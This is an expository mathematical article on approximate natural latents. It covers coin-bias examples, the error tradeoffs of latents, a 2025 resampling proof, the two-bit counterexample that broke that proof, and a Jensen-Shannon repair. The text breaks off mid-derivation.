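Wentworth and Lorell's example of an approximate natural latent is the unknown bias Λ of a coin, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If X is one batch of n tosses and Y is another, Λ mediates exactly between X and Y.

To find the redundancy errors, write G(m) for the information that m tosses give about the bias. Someone who has seen Y and then sees X goes from n tosses to 2n, so

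I(Λ;X|Y) = G(2n) − G(n),

and the other redundancy error is the same. X can inform us about Y only by way of the bias. The mutual information is therefore what X reveals about the bias, less the part that would still be news to someone who had seen Y:

I(X;Y) = G(n) − [G(2n) − G(n)] = 2G(n) − G(2n).

The number of heads in m tosses is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. Subtracting the average entropy of that number once the bias is known gives G(m) ≈ ½ log₂ m − 0.60 for large m. Each redundancy error therefore tends to half a bit, and

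I(X;Y) ≈ ½ log₂ n − 1.10.

The half bit remains however many tosses there are, because the second batch always doubles the data. Doubling the data narrows the uncertainty about the bias by a factor of √2, and log₂ √2 is ½. With more tosses, the gap between the two estimates of the bias shrinks, but the uncertainty in each estimate shrinks in proportion.

| Tosses per batch | I(X;Y), bits | Total stochastic error of the bias, bits | Error as a share of I(X;Y) |
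|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 105% |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.98 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.86 | 1.00 | 11% |

At ten tosses per batch, the constant latent has a smaller error than the bias. At a thousand, the bias is much better, but its error is still a quarter of the information the batches share. That fraction falls very slowly. Reducing it to a tenth takes nearly 5 million tosses per batch, and reducing it to a hundredth would take more than 10⁶⁰.

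A third batch of n tosses of the same coin is a better stochastic latent than the bias. It counts as a latent because one can generate it from its distribution given X and Y. The three batches are interchangeable, so all three errors equal the information that two batches share given the third. As n grows, this tends to ½ log₂ (4/3), or 0.21 bits, for a total of 0.62 bits. The third batch is a noisy version of the bias. The noise leaves some dependence between X and Y, but it reduces the redundancy error by more than it increases the mediation error.

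The same arithmetic applies to other models with unknown parameters. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) studies how much the past of a data series reveals about its future. If the data come from a model with d unknown parameters, this information grows like (d/2) log₂ n. The parameters together have a redundancy error of about d/2 bits for each batch. A six-sided die has five free parameters, so in the example with two batches of 500 rolls, the die's bias has a total error of about 5 bits. If all biases are equally likely, the batches share roughly 13 bits of information.

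Bialek and colleagues also found that the information can grow as a power of n when the unknown is a function, such as a smooth curve, rather than a fixed list of numbers. The error of the exact mediator then grows in proportion to the mutual information. If G(n) grows like √n, the total error is 1.4 times the mutual information however much data there is, so the constant latent does better than the function that generated the data.

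### Rounding the bias

As with the die, the bias has to be rounded before it can serve as a deterministic latent. Bins of width 1/√n keep roughly the digits that one batch of n tosses can resolve. For n = 1,000, that means about 32 bins.

We can estimate the errors by approximating the uncertainty about the bias with a normal distribution. Someone who has seen a batch is unsure of the bin only if the bias is close to a boundary. A boundary at b adds about 2.6 √(b(1−b)/n) bits to each redundancy error, as long as the bins are not too narrow. The number of boundaries grows like √n, which cancels the √n in this formula, so the redundancy errors settle at about 1 bit each as n increases. The mediation error is about 0.17 bits, because the tosses are still somewhat dependent given the bin.

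Doubling the width of the bins lowers the total. It also helps to round the proportion of heads in the first batch instead of the bias itself, because X then determines the latent exactly. For any latent that is a function of X, the mediation error is I(X;Y) − I(Λ;Y), and the total error is

I(X;Y) − H(Λ) + 2H(Λ|Y).

A good latent of this kind needs high entropy and must be easy to guess from Y. The next table compares several latents for 1,000 tosses per batch.

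| Latent | Mediation error, bits | Deterministic redundancy errors, bits | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.88 | 0, 0 | 3.88 |
| Median of the first batch | 2.94 | 0, 0.06 | 3.00 |
| Proportion of heads in the first batch, 16 bins | 0.60 | 0, 0.72 | 1.32 |
| Bias, 16 bins | 0.54 | 0.51, 0.51 | 1.56 |
| Bias, 32 bins | 0.17 | 1.0, 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Exact number of heads in the first batch | 0 | 0, 6.08 | 6.08 |

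The median, which the second batch nearly determines, is a good redund but a poor natural latent, because it leaves about three quarters of the dependence unexplained. A copy of the entire first batch, including the order of the tosses, would have an error of about 722 bits, far worse than anything in the table, because the second batch carries no information about that order.

Whether a total error of 1.3 bits is small depends on how much information the latent carries. The 16-bin proportion has 4 bits of entropy. By the inequality for two agents, an agent whose latent is the exact bias has at most 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the binned proportion, or 18 percent of its entropy. With a million tosses per batch, the translation between the two agents improves, even though no error falls. There are then about 500 bins of the corresponding width, so the latent has nearly 9 bits of entropy,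 and the uncertainty is still at most 0.72 bits, or 8 percent of that entropy.

A fixed threshold for the total error can also mislead in the other direction. If X and Y share a thousandth of a bit, the constant latent has an error of a thousandth of a bit and carries no information. We can therefore learn little from a small error unless we compare it with I(X;Y) or the entropy of the latent.

### The set of achievable errors

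Someone who cares more about mediation than redundancy, or the reverse, needs to know which combinations of errors are possible, not just the smallest total. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran study the same triples of stochastic errors that Csirmaz later used. Their region of tension contains every triple that some latent achieves, and every triple that is at least as large in all three entries as an achieved one. It includes the origin if and only if an exact natural latent exists. The constant latent and the two copy latents each have a single non-zero error, so they lie on the three axes.

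The region also describes a version of the Gács–Körner problem in which a helper sees both series and sends each of the two people a private message before they produce their common string. Each redundancy error is the number of bits per draw that the helper must send to one of the people, and the mediation error is the dependence per draw that remains once the common string is known. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran call this "assisted common information" and prove that its achievable rates are exactly the region of tension.

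The region is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. *Extended Gray-Wyner System with Complementary Causal Side Information* (2017) gives the argument for a closely related region. An independent coin toss chooses between two latents, and the new latent includes the result of the toss. Each error of the new latent is the average of that error for the two original latents. For instance, a mixture of the constant latent and the copy of X can have half the constant latent's mediation error and half the copy's redundancy error. A comment on *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* points out that deterministic latents can't trade errors this way, because the recorded toss would itself count as a redundancy error.

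The region also changes continuously with the distribution, which settles how seriously to take the fragility of exact latents. Moving a probability ε to different cells raises each error by at most

2h(ε) + ε log₂ max(|X|, |Y|),

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, and |X| and |Y| count the possible values. For the change of one part in a billion that destroyed the exact latent in the 4-by-4 table, the formula guarantees a latent whose total error is below 0.0000002 bits.

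If a pair of variables consists of several independent pairs, its region is the sum of their regions. One latent designed for all of them together does no better than separate latents designed for each, so the smallest total stochastic error of the combined pair is the sum of the smallest total errors of its parts. A thousand independent copies of a pair have a thousand times the error and a thousand times the mutual information, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

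### How low can the total go?

Any latent gives an upper limit on the smallest total error. A lower limit has to hold for every possible latent, and there are infinitely many. An identity that Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran use connects this problem to older ones. The total stochastic error of any latent is

I(X,Y;Λ) + 2I(X;Y|Λ) − I(X;Y).

The last term is fixed, so the best latent carries as little information about the pair as possible while leaving little dependence unexplained. If the mediation error must be zero, minimizing the total is the same as finding Wyner's common information. Wyner also considered a relaxed version that allows a mediation error of up to γ.

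Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, solved the relaxed version for jointly Gaussian variables. With correlation ρ between X and Y, and a correlation a left between them once the latent is known, the least information the latent can carry is

½ log₂ [ (1+|ρ|)(1−a) / ((1−|ρ|)(1+a)) ],

as long as a is at most |ρ|. The mediation error is −½ log₂ (1−a²). Putting both into the identity and minimizing over a gives a = ½. If |ρ| is above ½, the smallest total stochastic error is therefore

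log₂ (1+|ρ|) − 0.377 bits,

and if |ρ| is ½ or less, the constant latent is the best there is.

At a correlation of 0.9, X and Y share 1.20 bits and the smallest total error is 0.55 bits. At 0.99, they share 2.83 bits and the smallest error is 0.62 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, the mutual information grows without limit, while the smallest error stays at about 0.62 bits. Using a third batch of coin tosses as the latent gives the same error, because the proportions of heads in large batches behave locally like Gaussian variables with a correlation close to 1. This suggests that no latent for the coin does much better than a third batch, although the Gaussian theorem doesn't prove it.

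Exact answers for discrete variables are rarer. Gray and Wyner proposed a formula for the symmetric binary pair in 1974, and Yu proved it in *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources* (2022). According to Yu, no non-trivial discrete pair had an explicit solution before this proof. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) notes that even Wyner's original quantity, which allows no mediation error, is difficult to evaluate for most pairs.

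The usual methods for finding a guaranteed minimum don't apply, mainly because averaging two latents that mediate perfectly can produce one that doesn't, unless the new latent records which of the two was used. Numerical searches have the same problem. When Alfred and Jeremy moved from two values per variable to three, their optimizer kept getting stuck at latents that were only locally optimal.

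Two general lower limits apply to the error of a latent for an arbitrary finite pair. Csirmaz's inequality can give a good one, but only with a well-chosen pair of auxiliary variables. The other comes from Lorell's machine-checked theorem. By that theorem, the best deterministic latent's error is at most a constant factor times the best stochastic latent's, so the stochastic error is at least the deterministic error divided by that factor. A computer can find the best deterministic latent for small pairs by trying them all, because a finite pair has only finitely many that differ in more than their labels. But the smallest factor reported in the comments on Lorell's post is 96, so if the best deterministic latent has an error of half a bit, the theorem guarantees only that every stochastic latent has an error of at least 0.005 bits.

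## Does resampling a latent keep its errors small?

Resampling replaces a latent Λ with a fresh draw, Λ′, from its distribution given only one of the observables. The new latent always satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, but the other redundancy error can grow by any factor, even if Λ is a copy of X. The growth comes from very rare combinations of values, and it disappears under a different measure of error. For about six weeks in 2025, Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that the error could grow at most ninefold.

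To resample from Y, we look at the value of Y and draw Λ′ from P(Λ|Y), ignoring X. The joint distribution becomes

P(X,Y,Λ′) = P(X,Y) P(Λ′|Y),

which is one of the two redundancy factorizations, so I(Λ′;X|Y) = 0 whatever Λ was. Λ′ has the same joint distribution with Y as Λ had, and only its relation to X is new. An exact condition is much easier to use in a proof than an approximate one, because Λ′ is then just a noisy function of Y.

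We should also expect the other errors to stay small. If Λ is nearly a redund, X adds little to what Y reveals about Λ, so drawing the latent without using X should give almost the same joint distribution as before, and almost the same errors.

The coin tossed in two large batches behaves this way. Its bias has no mediation error and two redundancy errors of half a bit each. Resampling from Y means drawing a new bias from the posterior distribution given the second batch. Under the normal approximation, the new latent has no redundancy error for someone who sees Y and an error of ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits for someone who sees X. Its mediation error is ½ log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.29 bits. The total error rises only from 1.00 to 1.08 bits.

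*Abstractions as Redundant Information* had already applied resampling in 2022, to observables rather than latents. The procedure discards the value of one variable, draws it again given all the others, and repeats this many times. In the simplest example, one variable is a coin toss and the other is a written record of it. If the record is always right, each value can be recovered from the other whenever it is discarded. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each round has roughly a 20 percent chance of losing the original value, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it is left. For two observables with finitely many values, the only information that survives indefinitely is the component label.

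In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell used a single round of resampling, redrawing every observable at once, to construct a latent whose errors are within a constant factor of the best possible. Their proof required at least three observables. To handle two, they needed to know how redrawing a latent from one of the observables affects it.

### The proof of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell gave their answer in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They assumed that every combination of values has positive probability and that both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε. Their theorem was that, after resampling from Y,

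I(Λ′;Y|X) ≤ 9ε.

The mediation error of Λ plays no part in this. The proof has three steps, and the mistake is in the second.

The first step of the proof shows that it is enough to prove the ninefold bound for very small errors. Given any latent, we keep its value with probability z and otherwise replace it with a blank symbol. The blank carries no information about the observables, so both redundancy errors shrink to z times their original size. The redundancy error after resampling shrinks by the same factor, because blanking the latent before redrawing it has the same effect as blanking it afterward. If some latent broke the bound, a blanked version of it would break the bound with errors as small as we like.

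A commenter wrote that this step "feels like magic" and was suspicious of it for that reason. The step is correct, but it doesn't establish what the next step requires.

That step replaces KL divergence with something easier to handle. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q is

H²(P,Q) = Σ ( √p(x) − √q(x) )².

This is the ordinary squared distance between two vectors whose entries are the square roots of the probabilities. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality, so going from P to Q by way of a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. KL divergence does not obey it. But if P and Q give nearly the same probability to every outcome, we can expand the logarithm to second order. With natural logarithms, the result is

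D(P ‖ Q) ≈ 2H²(P,Q).

Wentworth and Lorell replaced each divergence with twice a squared distance. They argued that this approximation holds when the errors are small enough, because the distributions are then close together.

The rest is geometry. The redundancy error of Λ′ compares P(Λ|Y), from which we drew it, with the best prediction of it from X alone,

P(Λ′|X) = Σ P(y|X) P(Λ|y), summed over y.

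We can get from one to the other in three moves:

P(Λ|Y) → P(Λ|X,Y) → P(Λ|X) → P(Λ′|X).

The redundancy errors of Λ limit the average lengths of the first two moves. For the last move, P(Λ|X) is the average of P(Λ|X,y) over y, and P(Λ′|X) is the average of P(Λ|y) with the same weights. Averaging two sets of distributions with the same weights can't increase the mean squared distance between them, so the last move is no longer than the first. Three moves of at most √(ε/2) add up to at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that is 9ε.

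Numerical searches seemed to show that the bound could be much tighter. The largest ratio Wentworth and Lorell could find between the new redundancy error and the sum of the two old ones was about 4, which corresponds to a factor of 8 in the theorem. When they added the mediation error to the sum, the largest ratio was roughly 1. They expected that someone could cut one of the three moves and reduce the 9 to a 4.

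### Small distances and large ratios

Alfred and Jeremy were trying to improve the constant when they found the mistake, after about 20 hours working through the proof. The second-order approximation requires the ratio q(x)/p(x) to be close to 1, and a small distance between P and Q does not ensure this. Blanking a latent multiplies both probabilities by z, so it brings the distributions closer together without changing the ratio.

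Suppose one outcome has probability zp under P and zq under Q, and a second outcome has the remaining probability. As z shrinks, the divergence approaches z(p ln(p/q) − p + q), and twice the squared distance approaches 2z(√p − √q)². Both are proportional to z, so blanking never improves the agreement between them. The divergence is 2.2 times the approximation if p is 100 times q, and 6.4 times the approximation if p is a million times q. The discrepancy grows with the logarithm of p/q.

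In the discussion of the proof, Wentworth and Lorell soon agreed that the step was invalid. They had at first doubted that this problem invalidated the proof, because the third-order term in the expansion is multiplied by the outcome's probability, which goes to zero. But the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, so the third-order term never becomes negligible relative to it.

With natural logarithms, H²(P,Q) is never more than D(P ‖ Q), so small divergences guarantee small distances, and the three moves give a correct bound of 9ε on the average squared distance between P(Λ|Y) and P(Λ′|X). The proof fails only when it turns that distance back into a divergence.

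The theorem fails too. In Alfred and Jeremy's original counterexample, the new redundancy error was more than ten times the larger of the two old ones. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it into a family of examples in which this ratio has no upper limit. The theorem still fails if the mediation error is counted as well. In one of their examples, the new redundancy error was 3.39 times the sum of all three old errors, and they then found others for which this ratio also goes to infinity.

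Both teams had run into such examples earlier and attributed them to rounding errors. The counterexamples concentrate nearly all the probability on one outcome, and one that Lorell tested has probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic loses numbers that small when it adds them to numbers near 1. One of the pair spent a full day looking for the error in their code before considering that the theorem might be wrong. They switched to SymPy, which can calculate to any chosen precision, but found a bug in it that sometimes lost precision anyway, and ended up using Mathematica.

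### A counterexample with two bits

The same failure already occurs when X and Y are single bits. Let m be a small probability, and let the joint distribution be

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1 − 2m | m |
| X = 1 | 0 | m |

The only error of the copy latent Λ = X is H(X|Y). If Y = 0, then X must be 0, so Λ is uncertain given Y only when Y = 1. This happens with probability 2m, and X is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. The total error is therefore 2m bits under either the stochastic or the deterministic definition.

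If we now resample from Y, Λ′ is 0 when Y = 0 and a fair coin toss when Y = 1. X = 1 implies Y = 1, so once we know X = 1, Y gives no further information about Λ′. When X = 0, as happens almost always, Y is probably 0 and the probability that Λ′ = 1 is only about m/2. But if we also learn that Y = 1, that probability rises to one half, which is about 1/m times as large. The combination of X = 0 and Λ′ = 1 has probability m/2 and contributes about log₂(1/m) bits each time it occurs.

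To get the exact error, let t = m/(1 − m) be the probability that Y = 1 given X = 0. Given X = 0, Λ′ is 1 with probability t/2. Writing h for the entropy of a coin with the stated probability of heads, we have

I(Λ′;Y|X) = (1 − m) [ h(t/2) − t ]

≈ (m/2) ( log₂(1/m) + 0.44 ).

The redundancy error for someone who sees X is I(Λ′;Y|X). The mediation error, I(X;Y|Λ′), rises from zero to the same value. The two are equal because X and Λ′ are independent draws from the same distribution given Y, so swapping them in a formula doesn't change its value.

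| m | Total error of Λ, bits | New redundancy error, bits | Ratio to total error of Λ | Total error of Λ′ as a multiple of that of Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.02 | 0.035 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.002 | 0.0052 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 | 10 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 | 20 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁻²⁹ | 25 | 50 |

The ratio has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly as m shrinks. In this family, the ninefold bound fails only when m is below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so a numerical search could easily miss the failure. Wentworth and Lorell's other numerical finding, that the new error is at most about the sum of all three old ones, fails at much larger m. At m = 0.01, the new redundancy error is already 1.8 times that sum.

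The theorem assumed that every combination of values has positive probability. The table contains a zero, but the counterexample doesn't depend on it. All these errors change continuously with the probabilities, so giving each missing combination of X, Y and Λ a far smaller probability than the others barely changes the ratios.

Resampling from X would not have increased the errors here, since X determines Λ and the draw would reproduce it. But choosing the better observable doesn't always solve the problem. Let X consist of two bits, X₁ and X₂, and Y of Y₁ and Y₂. Give (X₁, Y₁) the distribution above, and let (X₂, Y₂) be an independent pair with the roles of the observables reversed. The latent (X₁, Y₂) has a total error of 4m bits. Resampling it from Y introduces errors into the copy of X₁, and resampling from X introduces errors into the copy of Y₂.

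For any fixed pair of variables with finitely many values, resampling does keep the redundancy error within a constant factor. A standard inequality limits the divergence D(P ‖ Q) to (2 + ln B) H²(P,Q), in natural units, if p(x)/q(x) never exceeds B. In our case the ratio to limit is that of P(λ|y) to P(λ′|x) for the same value of the latent. It can't exceed 1/P(y|x), because P(λ|y) enters the average that defines P(λ′|x) with weight P(y|x). Combining this with the correct bound on the squared distance gives

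I(Λ′;Y|X) ≤ 9 ( 2 + ln(1/p) ) ε,

where p is the smallest positive value of P(y|x). If p is one in a thousand, the factor is about 80. The two-bit example shows that some logarithmic dependence on p is unavoidable. A theorem about natural latents in general needs a factor that is the same for every pair of variables, and no such factor exists for resampling.

In the two-bit example, Λ is already a deterministic natural latent with a tiny error, and the error grows only when Λ is resampled. But *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* used resampling as the first step of a larger proof, so that proof failed too. In the discussion of the counterexamples, Wentworth and Lorell gave a more than 80 percent chance that the flaw was fatal "for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

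### Changing the measure of error

On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after learning of the mistake, Lorell published a theorem that does hold, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, W = (U + V)/2:

JS(U,V) = ½ D(U ‖ W) + ½ D(V ‖ W).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between U and V and shows us one draw from the chosen distribution. JS(U,V) is the average number of bits that the draw reveals about the toss. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, the property that the Hellinger distance was meant to supply in the earlier proof.

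Let Q, S and M be the three factorizations of the original joint distribution P:

Q = P(X,Y) P(Λ|Y),

S = P(X,Y) P(Λ|X),

M = P(Λ) P(X|Λ) P(Y|Λ).

Their Jensen–Shannon errors are ε₁ = JS(P,Q), ε₂ = JS(P,S) and εmed = JS(P,M). Resampling from Y makes ε₁ zero. Lorell proved that the other two errors become at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² for redundancy, and

(2√ε₁ + √εmed)² for mediation.

If every original error is at most ε, every new error is at most 9ε. The failed theorem had the same factor of 9, and here it also applies to the mediation error. Lorell also gives a looser bound of 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + εmed) on every new error.

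The proof keeps the idea of moving between distributions but needs no approximation. After resampling, the joint distribution is Q. Its redundancy error compares Q with

R = P(X,Y) P(Λ′|X),

in which the latent depends on X alone. We go from Q to P, from P to S, and from S to R. The lengths of the first two moves, measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, are √ε₁ and √ε₂. The move from S to R is at most √ε₁, because S and R come from averaging P and Q over y in the same way, and averaging cannot increase this divergence. The direct distance from Q to R is therefore at most 2√ε₁ + √ε₂.

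To bound the mediation error, we go from Q to P and then from P to M, which takes √ε₁ + √εmed. The last step is from M to the mediation factorization of the new latent. Both have the same P(Λ) and P(Y|Λ), because resampling from Y leaves the joint distribution of Y and the latent unchanged, so they differ only in how X depends on the latent. Discarding Y cannot increase the distance between P and Q, so this step adds at most another √ε₁.

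Lorell checked the bounds numerically on three binary variables, at random and with an optimizer that searched for violations, and found no counterexample. A reader ran a separate search, using code written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and also found none.

In the two-bit example, the copy latent has a Jensen–Shannon error of about 0.62m bits, all of it in ε₁. After resampling, the redundancy and mediation errors are each about 0.56m bits, within the theorem's bound of 2.5m, and the factor log₂(1/m) no longer appears. The rare combination of X = 0 and Λ′ = 1 still occurs, but its effect on the divergence is limited, however badly X predicts it.

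For the same reason, the theorem doesn't carry over to KL divergence. Two distributions with a small KL divergence always have a small Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the reverse isn't true. If the original latent has small KL errors, Lorell's theorem implies that the resampled latent has small Jensen–Shannon errors. We can't conclude that its KL errors are also small without a lower bound on the probability of the rarest combinations.

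One commenter on Lorell's theorem suspected that the problem was which distribution one averages over. D(P ‖ Q) can be small even when some outcomes are likely under Q and very unlikely under P, because it averages over P. Resampling makes Q the actual distribution, so those outcomes are then weighted by their probability under Q. The two-bit example supports this, because X = 0 and Λ = 1 never occur together before resampling, so no error depends on how well X would predict that combination.

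### Which divergence is the right one?

Wentworth and Lorell had already considered replacing KL divergence in 2024, when two agents 50 bits apart turned out to have very different natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, they noted that two distributions can have a small KL divergence without being close in every sense. They were reluctant to replace it because they hoped to connect the theory with thermodynamics, and for that they wanted information-based bounds that hold for errors of any size.

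The failure of the resampling theorem gave them a stronger reason to switch, but Lorell was unsure about the change even while publishing the Jensen–Shannon version. KL divergence has a well-understood meaning throughout information theory, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence looked "somewhat ad-hoc" to Lorell, who wanted a better reason to use it than that the proof worked.

Readers disagreed about what the justification should be. One argued that KL divergence ought to be asymmetric, because it measures how much worse a false distribution does at modeling a true one, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Another asked what this could mean for subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is the true one. A third defended KL divergence as the principled choice for natural latents. This reader argued that the theory is about which variables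 different minds will settle on, that minds should prefer models that make the world easy to compress and predict, and that KL divergence is exactly the expected extra code length from using the wrong model.

That last argument is the most persuasive, because the mediation error of a latent is the information lost by treating X and Y as independent once the latent is known. The Jensen–Shannon divergence's upper limit of 1 bit is also a drawback. Suppose X and Y are identical strings of random bits and the latent is constant. If the strings are 10 bits long, the mediation error is 10 bits by KL divergence and 0.99 bits by Jensen–Shannon. If they are 1,000 bits long, the KL error is 1,000 bits, but the Jensen–Shannon error barely rises, to 1.00, even though the latent leaves 990 more bits unexplained. Unlike KL errors, the Jensen–Shannon errors of independent parts also don't add up to the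 error of the whole.

Wentworth and Lorell also tried a compromise, which was to keep KL divergence but sum over the latent before comparing distributions. The mediation error would then be

D( P(X,Y) ‖ Σ P(λ) P(X|λ) P(Y|λ) ), summed over λ,

so that only predictions about the observables would count, and not an agent's internal variables. This doesn't work for redundancy. Both redundancy factorizations begin with P(X,Y), so summing over the latent always gives back P(X,Y), and every latent has a redundancy error of zero.

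Another commenter objected that the compromise could also hide real failures of mediation. For a latent that records whether two independent fair coins match, the ordinary mediation error is 1 bit. But if we treat the coins as independent given the latent and then average over its two values, we get two independent fair coins, which is the correct distribution, so the revised error is zero. An agent who learned the latent and relied on the factorization would still make bad predictions.

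The Gillen and Harwood team saw no need to change the measure. They had searched for a week, partly by hand, and found no pair of variables for which the best deterministic latent had more than twice the error of the best stochastic one. This suggested that the larger theorem was true with KL divergence and needed a different proof.

### Two factorizations in a row

While looking for that proof, Wentworth and Lorell found a result about KL divergence that is correct and close to the one they had lost. It concerns R, the distribution we get by making the latent depend on Y alone and then making the result depend on X alone. They proved, with help from a language model, that

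D(P ‖ R) ≤ D(P ‖ Q) + D(P ‖ S)

= I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X).

The error from applying both redundancy factorizations in turn is therefore at most the sum of the errors from applying each alone. This bound has no factor of 9, and it holds no matter how rare some values are.

They had hoped for a more general statement, covering factorizations according to any diagrams, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples. A version combining one redundancy condition with mediation held in the tests, but they had no proof. They planned to find a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, never increases when both distributions are factored in the same way, and equals the KL divergence at the starting distribution. Euclidean distance meets the first two requirements for the redundancy conditions, but they couldn't find a distance that met all three.

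The proof that worked does without such a distance. Since the latent depends on X alone in both S and R, and P and S agree on the joint distribution of X and Λ, the divergence splits exactly:

D(P ‖ R) = D(P ‖ S) + D(S ‖ R).

The distributions of the latent in S and R are averages over y of those in P and Q, with the same weights. KL divergence, like the other two measures, can't increase under such averaging. Therefore D(S ‖ R) ≤ D(P ‖ Q), which proves the result.

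Wentworth and Lorell hoped the chaining result would help repair the larger proof, but it bounds D(P ‖ R), which averages over the old distribution. The redundancy error of the resampled latent is D(Q ‖ R), which averages over the distribution that the new latent produces. In the two-bit example, D(P ‖ R) is about 1.72m bits, less than the sum of the original errors, 2m. But D(Q ‖ R) contains the term (m/2) log₂(1/m), because the latent is 1 in some of the cases where X is 0.

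## Does a stochastic natural latent guarantee a deterministic one?

A stochastic natural latent does guarantee a deterministic one, though the error can grow by a constant factor. If some latent over X and Y has total stochastic error ε, then some function of X and Y has total deterministic error at most Cε, and the same constant C works for every pair of variables with finitely many values. Lorell published a machine-checked proof on 11 August 2026. Lorell and Wentworth had offered a bounty for a proof nearly sixteen months earlier, and had learned about ten months earlier that their own proof was wrong.

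### The conjecture and its bounty

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of roughly ε. They would have accepted 2ε or 3ε. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones and shrink to zero along with ε. A damaging enough counterexample might have earned part of the money.

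Deterministic latents give two agents a cleaner guarantee, but stochastic latents are more general, and Wentworth and Lorell explain that they at first cared more about keeping the theory general enough to apply to real systems. The conjecture mattered because if every good stochastic latent comes with a good deterministic one, the theory can have both the cleaner guarantee and the generality.

For any single pair with finitely many values, some constant works. If the smallest possible stochastic error is above zero, dividing the smallest deterministic error by it gives a finite ratio. If the smallest stochastic error is zero, the pair has an exact natural latent, and the component label has no error of either kind. The hard part is ruling out a sequence of different pairs, perhaps with more and more values, along which the ratio grows without limit.

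Most early attempts at a proof involved rounding the latent, as one would round the bias of a coin, and then trying to show that this reintroduced little dependence between the variables. But some latents can't be rounded this way. In a symmetric binary pair, for example, the latent may be a single noisy bit, and making it deterministic means replacing it with something quite different.

We can find the best deterministic latent for such a pair exactly. The four combinations of X and Y form a square in which neighbouring corners share a value of X or a value of Y. If a function of X and Y isn't constant, its value must change at least twice on a trip around the square. Each change costs h(q)/2 bits, where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. For example, if the function takes different values at (0,0) and (0,1), then someone who sees X = 0, which happens half the time, has h(q) bits of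 uncertainty about it. The two redundancy errors of any non-constant function therefore add up to at least h(q). A copy of X achieves this with no mediation error, and the constant latent costs I(X;Y) = 1 − h(q), so the smallest total deterministic error is

min { h(q), 1 − h(q) }.

The copy is better when q is below about 0.11, and the constant is better above it. A construction that starts from a noisy latent must therefore switch from the copy to the constant as q passes 0.11, although the noisy latent may change gradually. One person who worked on the bounty studied two tosses of a coin with two equally likely biases, k and 1 − k, which is another way to generate a symmetric binary pair. None of the constructions they tried switched at the right point.

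Another reader thought that a pair built from three random bits, which is also a symmetric binary pair with q about 0.10, might be a counterexample. The reader tested seven simple deterministic latents, and the largest single error of each was more than five times that of one noisy latent. By the same measure, the function that records whether both bits are 1 is only about 2.5 times worse than the noisy latent, because it divides its redundancy error almost equally between the observables. In total error, the best deterministic latent has 0.47 bits and the noisy latent has 0.27, a ratio of about 1.7.

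### The August 2025 argument

Wentworth and Lorell announced in August that they had solved the problem themselves. Their proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* starts from a latent Λ with three errors of at most ε and assumes that every combination of X, Y and Λ has positive probability.

First, resample Λ from one observable, say X. The new latent Λ′ has I(Λ′;Y|X) = 0, and by the resampling theorem that Wentworth and Lorell then believed, I(Λ′;X|Y) is at most 9ε. They bounded the mediation error with a neat trick. The joint distribution after resampling is

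P(X,Y) P(Λ|X) = P(X,Λ) P(Y|X),

so redrawing the latent from X has the same result as keeping the latent and redrawing Y from X. The three natural latent conditions are symmetric, so we can treat Y as a latent over X and Λ, and apply the resampling theorem to it. Its redundancy error after the redraw is the mediation error of Λ′, which is therefore also at most 9ε.

Next, we replace Λ′ with a Pareto-optimal latent that is at least as good on all three errors, and call this replacement Λ from here on. A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent improves on one of its errors without making another worse. I(Λ;Y|X) is still zero, since the replacement can't increase it and errors can't be negative.

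A Pareto-optimal latent should minimize some weighted sum of the errors,

α I(X;Y|Λ) + β I(Λ;X|Y) + γ I(Λ;Y|X).

If we change P(λ|x,y) slightly at a minimum, the sum can't fall. Calculus turns this into a first-order condition, which holds for every value λ that can occur with x and y:

α log [ P(λ|x,y) P(λ) / ( P(λ|x) P(λ|y) ) ] + β log [ P(λ|x,y) / P(λ|y) ] + γ log [ P(λ|x,y) / P(λ|x) ] = μ(x,y),

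where μ(x,y) is the same for all those values of λ. Because the latent depends on X alone, P(λ|x,y) equals P(λ|x) and the last logarithm is zero. Now suppose two latent values, λ₁ and λ₂, can both occur with the same x. Subtracting the condition for one from the condition for the other gives

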